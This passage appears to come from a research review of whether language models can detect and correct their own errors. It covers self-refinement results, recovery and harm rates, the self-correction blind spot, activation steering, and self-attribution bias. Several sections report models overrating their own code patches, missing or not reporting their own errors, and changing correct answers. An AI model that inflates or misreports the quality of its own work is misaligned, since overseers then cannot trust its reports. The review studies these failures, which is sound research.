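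Advice from other people seems hard to replace. In 1.2 million observations from three guessing competitions, averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, more so when there was a delay between the guesses. But the average of many guesses by the same person was barely better than the average of two guesses by different people.

### Speaking as an observer

One reason to expect third-person language to help is the actor-observer asymmetry, the supposed tendency to explain our own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. For example, a student who fails an exam blames unfair questions, while her classmate thinks she is lazy. If this tendency were general, a student who thought about herself as an observer would might be more willing to look for faults in her own work.

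The evidence for a general actor–observer asymmetry is poor. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) summarises Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies. The average effect was between d = −0.015 and 0.095, depending on the method, and fell to zero after correction for possible publication bias. The asymmetry appeared for negative events, such as failures, but reversed for positive ones. That pattern looks more like people protecting their self-image than a general effect of viewpoint. Malle and colleagues also ran six new studies and again did not find the classic asymmetry, although actors and observers differed in other ways when they explained intentional actions.

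The asymmetry still holds for failures, but this has limited bearing on premise 2, because people start explaining a failure only after they know that something went wrong. A student who stops blaming the exam questions may study harder next time, but she won't have found the mistake in her answer by doing so.

No one in these experiments, or in those of Grossmann and Kross or Bremner, was asked to check their own finished work in the third person. Third-person self-talk could still help people find errors they miss because they are anxious or defensive. Until someone tests that directly, premise 2 rests on an analogy with people who were deceived about who wrote the argument, whereas people using distanced self-talk know the work is their own.

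## What models can correct without outside help

Premise 3 is that models leave errors that they could correct. If they don't, a change of viewpoint can't help. The most direct test is intrinsic self-correction, where a model revises its answers without outside help, because each wrong answer it fixes is an error it was able to correct but at first did not. Much of the debate over self-correction has been about whether models fix more answers than they make wrong.

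### From Self-Refine to the first failures

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, they reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The hope behind such methods, as Kamoi and colleagues put it, was that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them".

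The gains were uneven. In a dialogue task, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised replies 74.6% of the time, but on school maths problems no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, the gain on maths rose to more than 5 points. The models could therefore fix some errors they had not detected on their own, as premise 3 describes.

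Huang and colleagues then found that models lost accuracy when they revised their answers without outside help. On a sample of 200 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop it from revising anything already right, it reached 97.5%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one round of self-correction cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 lost accuracy with all three wordings of the request to revise, though the size of the loss varied.

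Huang and colleagues also found that some of the earlier gains came from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them. Revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44% to 67%. With a clearer first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the words before revision and 75.1% after.

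Comparisons should also account for the number of responses, because a model that checks its work produces several for each question. On GSM8K, three copies of a model scored 83.0% after debating their answers over two rounds. Taking the most common of nine independent answers, which used the same number of responses, scored 88.2%. Checking may therefore improve on the first answer by less than generating more answers and taking the most common one.

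In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found both problems throughout the literature. Some experiments used correct answers that nobody would have in practice, and others compared the revision with a first answer that a better prompt would have improved. They concluded that no major study had shown prompted models correcting their own best answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. On other tasks, the main difficulty was producing the feedback, since models could usually improve an answer once they had reliable criticism of it.

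### Training models to check themselves

Those results came from models not trained specifically to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the model revised its answers to a set of competition maths problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. It corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

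Training the model to imitate successful corrections did not solve this. One version kept changing right answers to wrong ones, and another, which also trained on examples of right answers left unchanged, stopped correcting anything. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of errors made by an earlier version but worse at correcting the errors it was now making, so a test on only the earlier, off-policy errors would have missed this failure.

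Kumar and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model on its own attempts, with extra reward when its second attempt improved on its first. Revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before this training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Most of this change came from a drop in the share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

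Reasoning models do much of their checking while producing their first answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that began to stop and re-examine its work during reinforcement learning, with a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait". The developers called this an "aha moment". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found similar self-checking in the base model before this training, and found that more of it did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

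*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what this re-examination achieves in eight reasoning models. It compared the first answer in each chain of working with the final one, and found that over 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged. A model should leave a right answer alone, but these models scored between 30% and 80% on the two hardest tests, so they had errors left to fix. The checking used between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that when the first step was wrong, the final answer usually was too.

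Training on examples with a lot of checking improved models mainly by making their first answers more accurate. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, models trained on solutions with six successive candidate answers beat models trained on solutions with one by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3.

### When a second attempt pays

Whether revision pays depends partly on how good the first answers were. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the harm rate and *r* the recovery rate. After revision, the right answers consist of those that were right and survived, *a*(1 − *h*), and those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − *a*)*r*. The new accuracy is therefore

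*a′* = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Subtracting *a* gives a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*, which is positive only when

*r*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If half the first answers are right, revision raises accuracy when the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate. At 90% accuracy, the model has nine right answers it could spoil for every wrong one it could fix, so the recovery rate must be more than nine times the harm rate. A model that spoils 5% of its right answers must then fix more than 45% of its wrong ones to raise its accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than 19 times the harm rate.

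Falling accuracy in the early experiments is a good reason not to use self-correction, but it isn't evidence against premise 3, which depends only on the recovery rate. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 started at 95.5%, with nine wrong answers out of 200. When the researchers kept its right answers from being changed, it corrected four of the nine, a recovery rate of 44% on a very small sample. Even at that rate, self-correction would lower overall accuracy if GPT-4 spoiled slightly more than 2% of its right answers.

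### Severity and discrimination

A critic can catch more faults through better discrimination (telling good work from bad more accurately) or through greater severity (rejecting all work more readily).

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a cautious critic with *r* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.02 fixes 30 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 18 of the right ones, which raises accuracy from 0.900 to 0.912. A harsher critic with *r* = 0.40 and *h* = 0.06 fixes 40 and spoils 54, which lowers accuracy to 0.886. A test made up only of wrong answers would rank the harsher critic higher, even though the model would be more accurate with no critic.

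These could even be the same critic with a lower and a higher standard. If it scored every answer out of 10, rejecting everything below 6 instead of below 4 would increase both rates without changing the scores or their AUROC. The AUROC of yes-or-no verdicts is harder to interpret. If each critic fixes every fault it catches and spoils every sound answer it rejects, the AUROC is 0.64 for the cautious critic and 0.67 for the harsh one, the reverse of their order by accuracy. AUROC gives the two rates equal weight, however rare faults are. To compare two ways of asking for a review, we need both rates and the starting accuracy.

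The wording of a request can change how severely a model judges its own answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gave 11 models the same first answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages, followed by one of five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with a neutral request to double-check. When the models were pushed harder to change their answers, the number of right answers they spoiled rose more than the number of wrong answers they fixed. A third-person prompt that happened to sound more sceptical could have the same effect.

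Newer models can also be too severe. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. All 19 were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, of which they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2%. On one type of task, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers rejected every attack designed to fool them but accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions. This is evidence about severity in general, because the models were not judging their own work.

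### Recovery and harm in recent models

Zhang's main study, from September 2026, covers 29 models with publicly available weights. Each answered questions from up to three tests and then revised its answers without any new information. The tests were BoolQ (the yes-or-no questions), GSM8K and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

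For some models Zhang gives the full counts, from which we can calculate how large *r*/*h* was and how large it needed to be:

| Model and test | First accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | *r*/*h* | Needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
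| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 14.5 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 2.5% | 27.3% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their errors. The smaller one also changed almost a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 points because it had so few correct answers to begin with. If it had started at 80% accuracy, the same rates of fixing errors and changing correct answers would have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points.

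That low starting accuracy also makes the gain hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, but in Zhang's study even Qwen2.5-72B, which is much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 40.9%. Short answer limits may be part of the reason. In one run that Zhang describes in detail, the model had 256 tokens for its answer. If a model had too little room to work on its first attempt, the second may have helped mainly by giving it more. This is close to the weak starting point that Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

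All five reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.6 to 6.5 points on GSM8K, so a separate review can still help a model that has already reasoned at length. The same caution applies, because Zhang also limited the reasoning in at least some runs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts.

Zhang also trained simple classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether the model should revise it. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier decided. The first answer therefore seems to contain some information about whether revising will help, such as how confident the model was. But Zhang used the correct answers to train the classifiers, and calls these results exploratory.

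Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026) report better results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five models or model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Pro, on tasks they expected to suit self-correction. The clearest success was on SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires evaluating the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. The published breakdown implies that the models fixed between half and all of their wrong answers. One model changed about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the others changed fewer than 1%.

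SAT is the best evidence for premise 3, because low harm and high recovery together suggest that the models were distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The faulty function from the start of the report is a similar case, since working out what `lines[-n:]` returns when n is 0 takes one line of reasoning, provided the model considers that case.

Results differed on other tasks. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% even though it abandoned almost two thirds of its right answers. A model that abandons most of its right answers is probably choosing again rather than finding mistakes, but choosing again can still raise the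 score when nearly all the first answers are wrong.

Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rate the parts of the reasoning benchmark by how easily a solver could check an answer. Self-correction helped more where checking was easier (rank correlation 0.65). In the word game Codenames, where clues vary in quality and have no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. The study compares revised answers only with first answers, so it does not show that self-correction beats using the same computation for several independent attempts.

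*AhaPro* (2026), from November, tests newer models on Chinese picture puzzles. It looks for changes of answer within a model's reasoning, made without any request for a review. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max first settled on a right answer for 101 puzzles and a wrong one for another 101. It then fixed 23 of the wrong answers and changed 6 of the right ones to wrong ones, for a gain of 8.4 points. If 90% of its first answers had been right, the same two rates would have lowered its score by about 3 points. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash fixed only 3 of 99 wrong answers and gained nothing overall, after the researchers set aside one case where the two answers were variants of the same idiom.

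None of these studies gives recovery and harm rates for GPT-6 Astra or for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The formula suggests that stronger models need a much lower harm rate for a review to improve their accuracy, because they get more first answers right. Their remaining errors are also ones they missed in whatever checking they did while reasoning. Gemini Pro fits this pattern. It improved on every benchmark in Stav and colleagues' study, but by less than 1.5 points on the hard reasoning questions.

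### Noticing, locating and fixing

A recovery rate does not show which part of the process failed when an error survives. The model may not notice that anything is wrong, may notice but blame the wrong step, or may find the right step and be unable to repair it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to separate detection, localisation and correction. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, collected the wrong answers and tested each ability on them:

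| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Called its answer incorrect | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Corrected it when asked to check | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Corrected it after naming the faulty step | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between detecting and correcting errors is more interesting. Claude 3 Haiku almost never called its wrong answers incorrect, but it corrected nearly three times as many as it detected, presumably by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. A corrected answer therefore doesn't prove that the model recognised its error.

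GPT-3.5-Turbo's high detection rate is just as ambiguous. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer incorrect would have scored 100%. Without knowing how often GPT-3.5-Turbo rejected its correct answers, we can't tell whether it was good at distinguishing them from wrong ones or just tended to call answers incorrect.

Li draws two further conclusions that the data support less well. The first is that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. This rests largely on DeepSeek-Chat correcting 5 of its 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. The second is that pointing to the faulty step makes every model worse at correcting errors. Two models did get worse, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected 8 errors with the hint and 5 without. The hints also came from the models themselves,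 so many may have pointed to the wrong step. Earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, which Zhang cites, found that models could correct reasoning errors when told where the errors were, even though they could not find the errors themselves.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, given the correct solutions, marked the first faulty step in mathematical derivations by four small open models. Of the 2,017 derivations with a faulty step, 231 (about 11%) still ended in the right answer. That count does not show whether the models missed the other errors or noticed them but could not fix them. *ReFlect* (2026) found that models rarely corrected wrong answers to long reasoning problems even after feedback on what was wrong. They reached the right answer in only 5% to 16% of cases, whether the feedback was a written critique, a set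 of rules or the output of a program.

Models can also notice a fault and not report it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave recent models sound engineering problems and versions with a flaw that made them impossible. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7. Skill at solving problems evidently does not determine how readily a model rejects flawed ones. However, the results were unstable, and Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 flawed problems in one round of testing and 12 in another. The flaws were also in the questions, so the models were not judging their own work.

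Outside feedback helps with several of these difficulties. For example, running the function with n = 0 exposes the fault however the developer words the question. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten AI agents that could run commands and see the results. Their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between their first complete attempt and their final one, and when a check reported an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. Many wrong solutions still survived. For much programming work, this kind of checking is the realistic alternative to intrinsic self-correction.

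Premise 3 is true of some errors. Without new information, models often fix between a fifth and a half of their wrong answers, and more when answers are easy to check. Some of these corrections are lucky second attempts, which do not require the model to detect an error in the first. The model cannot fix, or even detect, many of the remaining errors.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) suggests why a model may miss its own errors. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, some their own and some from the other five. Each judgment took place in a fresh context that did not identify the answer's author. After allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models'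 wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. The models may have recognised their own style, but a simpler explanation is that whatever led a model to misread an image the first time led it to misread the image again. New wording would not remove that cause. It could help only with errors the model can recognise in other circumstances, as in the self-correction blind spot, where a model corrects an error in the user's turn but misses the same error in its own.

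## Correcting an error in one's own turn and in the user's

Premise 4 is that models leave errors they could correct uncorrected because the work is their own. A fair test must use an error that the model knows how to correct, and must vary whose error it appears to be while changing as little else as possible. Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised) for this purpose.

### The same error in two turns

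Tsui plants the same error in either the assistant turn or the user turn. When the assistant turn gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, the model ends the turn without correcting it. When the user's message gives the same answer, the model replies that it is wrong and that the answer is 2, so the model can do the arithmetic needed to correct the error in its own turn.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. The easiest consists of 286 trivial tasks, such as adding one to a number or naming the next letter of the alphabet, each with a wrong answer. For the second, Tsui had GPT-4.1 insert one mistake into each of 1,313 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The hardest contains 448 solutions to more difficult maths problems, with mistakes that a language model actually made.

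Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model ends up with the right answer. Tsui compares the two versions with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn / accuracy with the error in the user turn).

If a model reaches the right answer 36.3% of the time when the error is in the assistant turn and 55.6% of the time when it is in the user turn, its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, or 34.7%. A value of zero means the model is right equally often in both cases.

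The ratio also falls if a model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. The figures in this example come from Llama-3.1-8B after Tsui trained it on examples of error correction. Before training, its accuracy was 1.9% in the assistant turn and 65.2% in the user turn, a blind spot of 97.1%. Training reduced the blind spot to 34.7%, mostly because the model got better at correcting errors in its own turn. If user-turn accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot after training would have been 44.3%.

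### How large the gap is

Across 14 non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%. A model with that blind spot that fixed 80% of the errors in the user turn would fix only about 28% of the same errors in its own. The average accuracies were:

| Errors | In the user turn | In the assistant turn | In the assistant turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial tasks | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
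| GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models varied widely on the trivial tasks. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user turn but 42.7% of those in its own. The gap also appeared outside maths, as four models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on puzzles about logical order and shuffled objects.

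Reasoning models mostly had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did better with errors in their own turn than with those in the user's. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 91.6% on GSM8K errors in its own turn and 88.9% on those in the user's. But the 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial tasks. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, using the same weights. On errors in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 84.3% accuracy with reasoning and 11.7% without, so the same weights could produce the corrections but rarely did without reasoning.

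### "Wait" and the training data

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the assistant turn cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. This may be because the model can no longer end its turn there, and because text following "Wait" usually reconsiders what came before. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* reports that four small open models similarly moved away from mistaken lines of reasoning when researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty.

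Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often adding "Wait" might make a model abandon a correct answer. A model can't score well just by rejecting everything, because it has to reach the right answer. But a developer who doesn't know which answers are wrong would have to add "Wait" to all of them, including the correct ones.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. These examples mostly show polished answers, so they rarely include an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it. Tsui counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in eight training datasets. The median example contained none in five ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large reasoning datasets.

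To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the traces were about subjects other than maths, so the model had probably learned a general habit of checking and correcting rather than the maths in the test. Reinforcement learning can also improve recovery from errors. In *Steepest Paths First*, a 2026 study of how such training changes a model, researchers altered one digit in each of 193 partial solutions and found that the trained model was better at continuing from them to the right answer.

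*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a more theoretical explanation, based on how an error spreads through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Tsui's explanation is that the model lacks practice at correcting an assistant turn, which is quite different from a person's attachment to their own opinion. The two explanations may be compatible, because training determines how a model's attention behaves.

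### What changes inside the model

Tsui also compared the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For each problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error, once with the error in the assistant turn and once with it in the user turn. Tsui then subtracted the second set from the first and averaged the differences over many problems. Tsui calls the result the conversational-role direction. It captures how moving the error from the user turn to the assistant turn changes the activations, whatever the problem is about.

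If this difference helps to cause the blind spot, removing some of it should make the model correct more errors in its own turn. Tsui subtracted multiples of the direction from the activations at one layer of two models, a technique called steering. As controls, Tsui steered the models the opposite way and along a random direction of the same length. The results on the GSM8K errors, with three times the direction subtracted, were:

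| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the assistant turn, no steering | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Steered towards the user-turn state | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Steered the opposite way | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| Steered in a random direction | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| Error in the user turn, no steering | 65.2% | 89.5% |

The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the activations would have had the same effect. The direction also worked on problems Tsui had not used to calculate it, raising Llama's accuracy on the trivial tasks from 13.6% to 48.6%. With stronger steering, Llama sometimes wrote the marker for a new assistant turn before it corrected the error, as though the text so far had been a user's message.

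However, steering closed only part of the gap. Even at the strongest setting, five times the direction, accuracy on the GSM8K errors reached 31.4% for Llama and 60.8% for Qwen. Under strong steering, Llama's accuracy on the trivial tasks also fell back to 27.3%. Both models were small, so larger ones may work differently.

"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui found that adding the word shifted activations along the conversational-role direction by only 0.09 times the direction in Llama and 0.01 times in Qwen, whereas steering needed multiples of three and five. "Wait" still greatly improved correction in both models, so a model can start correcting an error without first representing it as the user's.

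*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a similar internal difference between roles by comparing how a Qwen model represents the same dialogue from the user's and the assistant's perspective. Steering the model along this difference made it write more like a user. This supports the idea that models represent conversational roles internally, but the experiment did not test error correction.

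### Author, marker or new turn

Tsui's design cannot separate the effect of role from that of position, so a large blind spot does not show that the model is lenient because it regards the error as its own. If the user has just written "The answer is 3", the model's reply has to say something about it, whereas if the assistant turn already contains a complete answer, the model can naturally end the turn there.

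Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's earlier reasoning and kept tasks where the model did not point out the error unprompted. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the false claim word for word in a user message, in a tool's output, or in a part of the system message labelled "memory". In every version, the model had a new turn and a request to look for errors.

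Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 16.7% of 30 maths tasks when the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The rate rose to 43.3% when a user message repeated the claim and to 70.0% when the memory block repeated it. The corresponding rates for Llama-3.3-70B were 0%, 60.0% and 86.7%. At least one such change significantly increased the rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

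Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%. Warning the model about its own errors did not help. A warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%, and a warning about its arithmetic lowered it to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the role label is largely responsible, but their other controls make this less certain. Putting the repeated claim in brackets or neutral tags, without assigning it to anyone, raised Qwen's rate to between 33.3% and 40.0%, nearly as high as the user message did. Putting it in the system message under a nonsense label gave 30.0%. For this model, much of the benefit may have come from setting the claim apart as something to discuss, and the word "memory" seems to have added to it.

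The changes in role also made no significant difference to the final answers, though samples of 30 could easily miss a moderate one. With the false claim only in its own reasoning, Qwen still reached the right answer in 76.7% of tasks, and Llama in 70.0%. The models often worked out the correct value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong, which would matter to a developer who wants a list of faults.

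Another result fits the blind spot better. On maths tasks that Qwen had previously solved, it adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, tool or memory block. This is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 76.7% accuracy in the other test, although the two tests used different tasks and prompts.

An error in the context can also mislead a model regardless of who appears to have made it, so changing the apparent author would not remove this effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult science questions after showing them wrong answers from the user or the assistant. When the models answered incorrectly, they repeated an error from the context more than 75% of the time. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that failed attempts made reasoning models more likely to make similar mistakes,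 even when the attempts were labelled incorrect.

### Planted errors and the model's own

A model may not process a planted error as its own, despite the assistant marker. G. and Lindsey provide some evidence of this. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When someone had, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 on the five topics they examined in detail.

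The text is equally foreign to the model in both turns, so the model recognising its own style cannot explain the blind spot. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test what happens when a model does recognise its style. Moving a model's real work to the user turn may not hide who wrote it, because some models respond differently to their own writing there too.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves. When three small models were given their own wrong answers in the user turn, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions, whereas the models in the main experiment corrected 88.1% of the planted GSM8K errors in the user turn. Models apparently lacked the ability to fix most of their own errors, though they had it for most planted ones.

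Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, since a model may have that knowledge and still miss an error in the user turn. However, the figures could be too high as estimates of the effect of the turn itself. Tsui had selected errors that the models left uncorrected, so accuracy in the original turn was zero by construction. Presenting the errors again gave each model a second attempt, which may sometimes have succeeded by luck or because the model looked again. A fairer comparison would also ask the model to reconsider the error while leaving it in the assistant turn.

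### How much room this leaves for distancing

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and third-person wording lets it fix a tenth of its errors, which is close to the top of Tsui's range. Accuracy would rise by one percentage point if the wording did no harm. But if the wording also made the model change just over 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, the gain would disappear.

Current models probably have less of this problem because many of them reason before they answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim in every trial, wherever it appeared. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Turning on reasoning removed this problem in Qwen3. However, none of these studies measured the blind spot in the newest models, such as Claude Fable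 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reasoning does not fully solve the problem. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted faulty passages in the reasoning of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When asked to judge a passage about an unrelated question, the larger models almost always recognised it as unhelpful. But when the same passage was placed at the start of their own reasoning, they often continued it and failed to answer the real question. Instructing the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy very little. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped more, but after passages that led to a wrong answer, accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

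Newer AI agents also struggle to recover from errors, though not necessarily because of who made them. In *SecondChance* (2026), no model working without help fully recovered in more than 21% of runs in any of the three test environments. With a repair plan, the best result was GPT-6.1-sol's 34%. These figures understate the models' ability because some of the errors were impossible to fix. But if an agent fails even with a repair plan, changing how it thinks about who made the error is unlikely to be enough.

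Researchers nonetheless cite the blind spot as a reason to separate a model from its work in other ways. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), for example, uses it to support reviewing work in a fresh session, but does not measure it there. The blind spot also differs from self-attribution bias, which concerns how a model rates its own actions when asked.

Third-person wording changes less than any of these tests do, because it leaves the work in the assistant turn. A new turn and a reason to look for faults may explain much of Tsui's gap, but the model gets both whether it is asked "Is this code correct?" or "Is your code correct?"

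## Rating one's own actions and outputs

Developers often want a model to judge its work rather than correct it. A coding agent may rate its own patch before a person merges it, or judge whether an action is safe before carrying it out. In these cases, Premise 4 becomes the claim that a model rates its own work too highly because the work is its own.

Researchers have studied two biases in how models rate their own work. Suppose a model has written the faulty function that returns `lines[-n:]`. It rates the function 8 out of 10 in the same conversation, but only 4 when a user pastes it into a new one. This difference is self-attribution bias, and the function's quality cannot explain it because the function is the same in both conversations. Now suppose a developer shows the model its own function next to another model's version, which handles zero correctly, and the model picks its own.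 This looks like self-preference, but the two functions differ, so the model may have misjudged the code for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

### One patch in three formats

Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias in ten models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one task, the models wrote patches for real problems from software projects and rated how correct the patches were. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues presented the patches in three formats:

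| Format | Where the patch appears | What the model rates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | In the user turn of a new conversation | "a proposed code patch" | 0.99 |
| Same turn | In the response that also gives the rating | "your patch" | 0.89 |
| Previous turn | In an earlier assistant turn | "the above patch" | 0.92 |

The AUROC was lower in the two formats that presented the patch as the model's own because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

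The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. In the text, the rater is Claude Sonnet 4, but in the caption of the accompanying plot, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's. Either way, the table compares one model with itself.

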